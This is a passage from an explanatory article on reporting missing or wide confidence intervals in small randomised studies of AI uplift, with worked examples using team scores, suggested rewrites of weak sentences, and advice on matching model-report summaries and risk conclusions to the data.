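|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | +60 points | +17 to +81 | Yes |
| B | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | +60 points | +16 to +80 | Yes |
| C | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | +10 points | −28 to +45 | No |
| D | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 points | −36 to +36 | No |

The researchers print intervals for tasks A and B but omit them for C and D, where they write that the chatbot made little difference. The missing intervals are slightly wider than the printed ones, and the data for task C are compatible with an uplift of more than 40 points. Without those intervals, readers may conclude that the large, alarming effects are uncertain and the small, reassuring ones are settled. That impression favours a developer who wants to release the model.

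Selective omission can also exaggerate uplift in later research. Anyone who combines results from several studies needs to know how uncertain each one is. A reviewer who could use only tasks A and B would calculate an average uplift of 60 points, compared with 32.5 points for all four tasks.

Researchers may leave an interval out without intending to mislead, because it is natural to describe a striking result in detail and dismiss a dull one in a sentence. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that incentives often push experimenters to report the test conditions that support a favourable hypothesis. They cite the drug company Merck as an example of misleading safety evidence in another industry, saying it obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

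Selective omission is easier to spot than many other kinds of bias. If two results share the same participants, type of outcome and method of analysis, but only one has an interval, the study's design, cost and schedule can't explain the omission.

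## How to state that an interval is missing

A developer can explain a missing interval in one paragraph, which should let readers check the reason, repeat whatever calculations are possible and see how the gap limits the conclusion. STREAM has no wording for a missing interval, but McCaslin and colleagues offer a template for explaining a missing comparison with human experts. The developer completes two sentences, one stating the reason for the omission and the other stating what it provides instead. In one of their invented examples, a developer names the export-control rules that made recruiting experts difficult and estimates that approval would have taken 6 to 12 months. The explanation for a missing interval should be equally specific, and it is usually easier to write because the reason is often just that there were too few teams.

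### The parts of the statement

The statement starts with how many people or teams the researchers assigned to each arm and how many they analysed. If the numbers differ, readers need to know what happened to the rest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for the number of exclusions, the reason for each, and the results with and without the excluded participants. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* includes a diagram that follows participants through a trial, but a sentence is enough for a study of ten people.

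Researchers should also explain any difference between the planned and actual sample. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the CONSORT checklist, quotes a hip trial that raised its target from 120 participants to 214. The researchers had assumed a standard deviation of 14 points, but a planned interim check found 18, and the trial's monitoring committee approved the increase. If anyone looked at the results before deciding when to stop recruiting, researchers should mention that in the statement, because repeated looks can raise the rate of false positives.

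The researchers should then report the results themselves. For a pass-or-fail outcome, the counts in each arm are the full data. For scores, the researchers should list every one, or one per team if they randomised teams, because readers can't try another method with only an average.

Researchers name the analysis they had planned, the missing interval, its confidence level and the reason it is missing. A reader can verify a reason such as "No 95% permutation interval exists with three teams per arm", but not "An interval was not feasible".

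The researchers then list the other methods they tried, including any that gave unwelcome results, and say whether each was planned or added later. If they tried four methods and report only the one with the narrowest interval, the result will look more certain than it is.

The conclusion should name the effects that the data leave open and, if possible, those they exclude, and "interpret with caution" does neither. The guidelines suggest testing a claim by writing it as one sentence with the population, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the comparison group, the study period and the limits of the claim. If the 95% interval is missing, the writer has to write something else in its place, which makes the gap hard to overlook.

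A sufficient sample can mean the smallest sample for which the planned interval exists, or the sample needed to answer the study's question, which is usually much larger. Researchers should calculate the larger number from the smallest effect that would matter, not from the effect the study found.

Finally, the researchers state whether they decided to omit the interval before or after they saw the results. The guidelines distinguish between disclosing a practice, sharing the documents behind it and having an independent party verify them. Saying that the decision came first is only disclosure. Linking to a dated plan lets readers check the date, and an outside institute that received the plan before the study can confirm it.

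### Three teams with AI and three without

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model helps novices plan a harmless laboratory project. It decides in advance that an uplift of 20 points out of 100 would require stronger safeguards. It plans to compare four teams with the model and four without it, but two teams withdraw before randomisation, so each arm has three teams of four people.

| Arm | Team scores | Average |
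|---|---|---|
| Model and internet | 54, 63, 75 | 64 |
| Internet only | 38, 47, 56 | 47 |

The developer had planned to calculate a 95% interval with a permutation test. With three teams per arm, the test's smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. The test therefore can't reject any effect size at the 5% level, so the 95% interval would include every number.

The finished paragraph in the model report could read:

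> We randomly assigned six teams of four novices, three to the model and the internet and three to the internet only, and analysed all six. We had planned for eight teams, but two withdrew before randomisation. Teams with the model scored 54, 63 and 75 out of 100, and teams without it scored 38, 47 and 56, an average difference of 17 points. We had planned to report a 95% interval from a two-sided permutation test, but with three teams per arm that method gives no finite 95% interval. Four per arm would have been enough. After the two teams withdrew and before anyone marked the work, we chose to report a 90% interval from the same test instead, and our dated analysis plan records the change. That interval is −2 to +37 points, assuming that the model adds the same number of points to every team's score. After seeing the scores, we added a 95% t interval, which assumes normally distributed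 scores and is −5 to +39 points. These results are compatible with no uplift and with an uplift well above 20 points, the level at which we would require stronger safeguards. If the true uplift is 10 points, we would need about 14 teams per arm for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 20 points, assuming team scores have a standard deviation of 10, or about 50 per arm if the standard deviation is 20.

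The paragraph gives two sample sizes for the safety question because six scores are too few to estimate how much teams vary. The observed standard deviation within arms is about 10, but the true value could easily be twice as large.

The upper end of the 90% interval, +37 points, is also a one-sided 95% upper limit, which is the limit needed for a safety claim. The developer failed to show that the uplift is below 20 points because this limit is too high, not because the 95% interval is missing.

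### When the interval exists but is wide

The study of ten people needs a different paragraph because nothing is missing:

> We randomly assigned five people to each arm and analysed all ten. Three of the five people with the chatbot passed, compared with one of the five without it, a difference of 40 percentage points. The 95% interval, which we calculated with Newcombe's method as planned, is −16 to +73 points. It is wide because only ten people took part. The chatbot may have lowered the success rate somewhat, made no difference or raised it by up to about 70 points. We therefore do not treat this study as evidence that the model gives little uplift, or as proof that it gives any.

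The interval of −16 to +73 points shows that the data are compatible with a rise of 70 points but hard to reconcile with a drop of 30, which a remark about the small sample would not convey. The explanation after the interval is also needed, because many readers won't know how to interpret the numbers alone.

### Four weak sentences

Romero-Severson and colleagues wrote the sentence about power in the table below. The other weak sentences are invented.

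| Weak sentence | Rewrite | What the rewrite adds |
|---|---|---|
| "The sample was too small for statistical analysis." | "With three teams per arm, our planned permutation test gives no finite 95% interval. Its 90% interval is −2 to +37 points." | The method that failed, the reason, and an interval that does exist |
| "No significant uplift was observed." | "One of five people passed in each arm. The 95% interval for the difference is −45 to +45 percentage points, so we cannot rule out a large uplift." | The counts, and the size of the uplift that the data leave open |
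| "The study was not sufficiently powered to yield statistically significant results." | "The final test confirmed the product for three of five people with AI and two of five without it, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% interval −32 to +60)." | The estimate and the range of effects that fit it |
| "These results are preliminary and should be interpreted with caution." | "One person's result changes an arm's success rate by 20 percentage points, so we did not use this study to choose the model's safeguards." | A reason for the caution, and a decision that readers can check |

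The third rewrite is possible only because Romero-Severson and colleagues printed every participant's result.

### What can stand in for an interval

A plot of individual results is the closest substitute for scores. Weissgerber and colleagues argue that summary statistics mean little unless there are enough data to summarise. In the physiology papers they reviewed, the smallest group in a figure typically had four independent observations, yet only 13.4% of the papers included a plot of individual observations. They provide free spreadsheet templates for these plots. If each team works both with and without AI, the plot should also connect each team's two scores so that readers can see whether most teams improved or one team improved a lot.

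In the three-team study, a plot would show that the weakest team with the model scored slightly below the strongest team without it, 54 against 56. But the plot doesn't show how much the difference would vary if the developer repeated the study with new teams, so it can supplement the 90% interval but not replace it. The scores should also appear as numbers, since readers can't calculate accurately from points on a graph.

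Plots also tend to hide people who dropped out. *Replacing bar graphs of continuous data with more informative graphics* recommends flow charts for showing lost observations. Researchers can also calculate how much the missing results could change the estimate. The usual approach, described in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, is to fill in the missing results in the two most extreme ways, which gives the largest and smallest estimates compatible with the observed data. Medical researchers call these the best case and the worst case for the treatment. In an uplift study, where success with AI may be the danger, "highest uplift" and "lowest uplift" are clearer labels.

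In the Los Alamos pilot, for example, the second-day comparison (3 of 5 people with AI against 1 of 4 without it) leaves out the fifth control participant, who had failed on the first day.

| Assumption about the fifth control participant | Control arm | Difference | Newcombe's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1 of 4 | +35 points | −23 to +70 points |
| Would have failed | 1 of 5 | +40 points | −16 to +73 points |
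| Would have passed | 2 of 5 | +20 points | −32 to +60 points |

The estimates for the two extremes are +20 and +40 points. That range excludes zero but isn't evidence of uplift, because it accounts only for the missing person and ignores chance among the other nine. One remedy, which the same article attributes to Gamble and Hollis, is to take the lowest and highest limits from the two extreme analyses, which gives −32 to +73 points. The method quickly becomes uninformative in small studies, because each missing person in a five-person arm moves the two extreme estimates another 20 points apart. *When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data* advises researchers to define such analyses in their statistical plan but accepts that later additions can be valid.

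A structured account of where participants failed serves a different purpose from an interval. In the Los Alamos results, six first attempts failed, five of them on the second day (three without AI and two with it). This suggests that the second day was the main obstacle in both arms, which would help someone design the next study, but it doesn't measure how much AI helped participants get past that obstacle.

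Such an account is more reliable if the researchers decide beforehand what to record. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend having several observers take notes independently and recording what people do instead of guessing what they think. An account of their own study should also identify where experts helped, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the AI, the internet or the expert got a participant past a difficult stage.

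Expert judgement can help readers interpret a result, but a range that experts suggest has no coverage, so it is not a confidence interval. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds that benchmark scores of 45% to 65% indicate a moderately concerning capability. Experts could set a threshold for an uplift study in a similar way. But even experienced experts can't tell from three teams' scores how the next three would score.

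A report should label an expert judgement as a judgement and describe how the experts reached it, for example: "Seven biosecurity experts read the teams' plans separately, and five thought that the model had given modest help. This is their judgement, and we did not calculate it from the scores." The report should also describe any disagreement. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a member of a developer's safety team finds the observations from an uplift study more worrying than its numbers, and the report explains how outside reviewers and senior managers responded.

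### The summary and the risk conclusion

Many readers will see only the summary of a model report, and a careful methods section won't help them if the summary is more confident. The developer in the three-team study could truthfully write that "the average uplift was 17 points, below our threshold of 20". But the one-sided upper limit is 37 points, so the study leaves open an uplift almost twice as large as the threshold. A summary with the same limit as the methods section would read:

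> Teams with the model scored 17 points higher on average than teams without it. With three teams per arm, we could not rule out an uplift above our threshold of 20 points (90% interval −2 to +37).

The risk conclusion then has to follow from that sentence. The developer could apply the stronger safeguards, since it has not shown that they are unnecessary. It could also argue from other evidence that the uplift is below 20 points, as long as it names that evidence and doesn't count the team study as support. It could not reasonably write that "our evaluations, including a randomised uplift study, indicate that the model is below the threshold".

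STREAM asks developers to explain how much each piece of evidence contributed to their risk conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a passage from an invented report, which treats a novice uplift study as primary evidence because the task closely resembled real conditions. The passage doesn't mention how precise the result was. Precision also matters, because a realistic study with three teams per arm may be the most relevant evidence a developer has and still be too imprecise to support the conclusion.

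Developers also need to specify which number a threshold applies to. The same invented developer lists an uplift of at least 30 percentage points as one of five conditions, any three of which would raise the model's risk level. It doesn't say whether the estimate has to reach 30 points or the interval only has to include 30. If one of five people passes in each arm, the estimate is zero, which doesn't meet the condition, but the interval extends to +45 points and would meet it. If the developer uses the estimate, it can avoid the higher risk level by running a study too small to be reliable. Using the upper limit instead gives it a reason to recruit more people.

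Under STREAM, a report should also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. In the three-team study, the one-sided upper limit from the permutation test is the highest score with the model minus the lowest score without it, or 75 − 38 = 37 points. For the limit to fall below 20 points, the best team with the model would have had to score less than 20 points above the worst team without it.

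In a summary table with a column for 95% intervals, a dash in this study's row could mean that nobody calculated one, that the developer withheld it or that none exists. A clearer entry that still fits in the cell is "None with 3 teams per arm; 90% interval −2 to +37".
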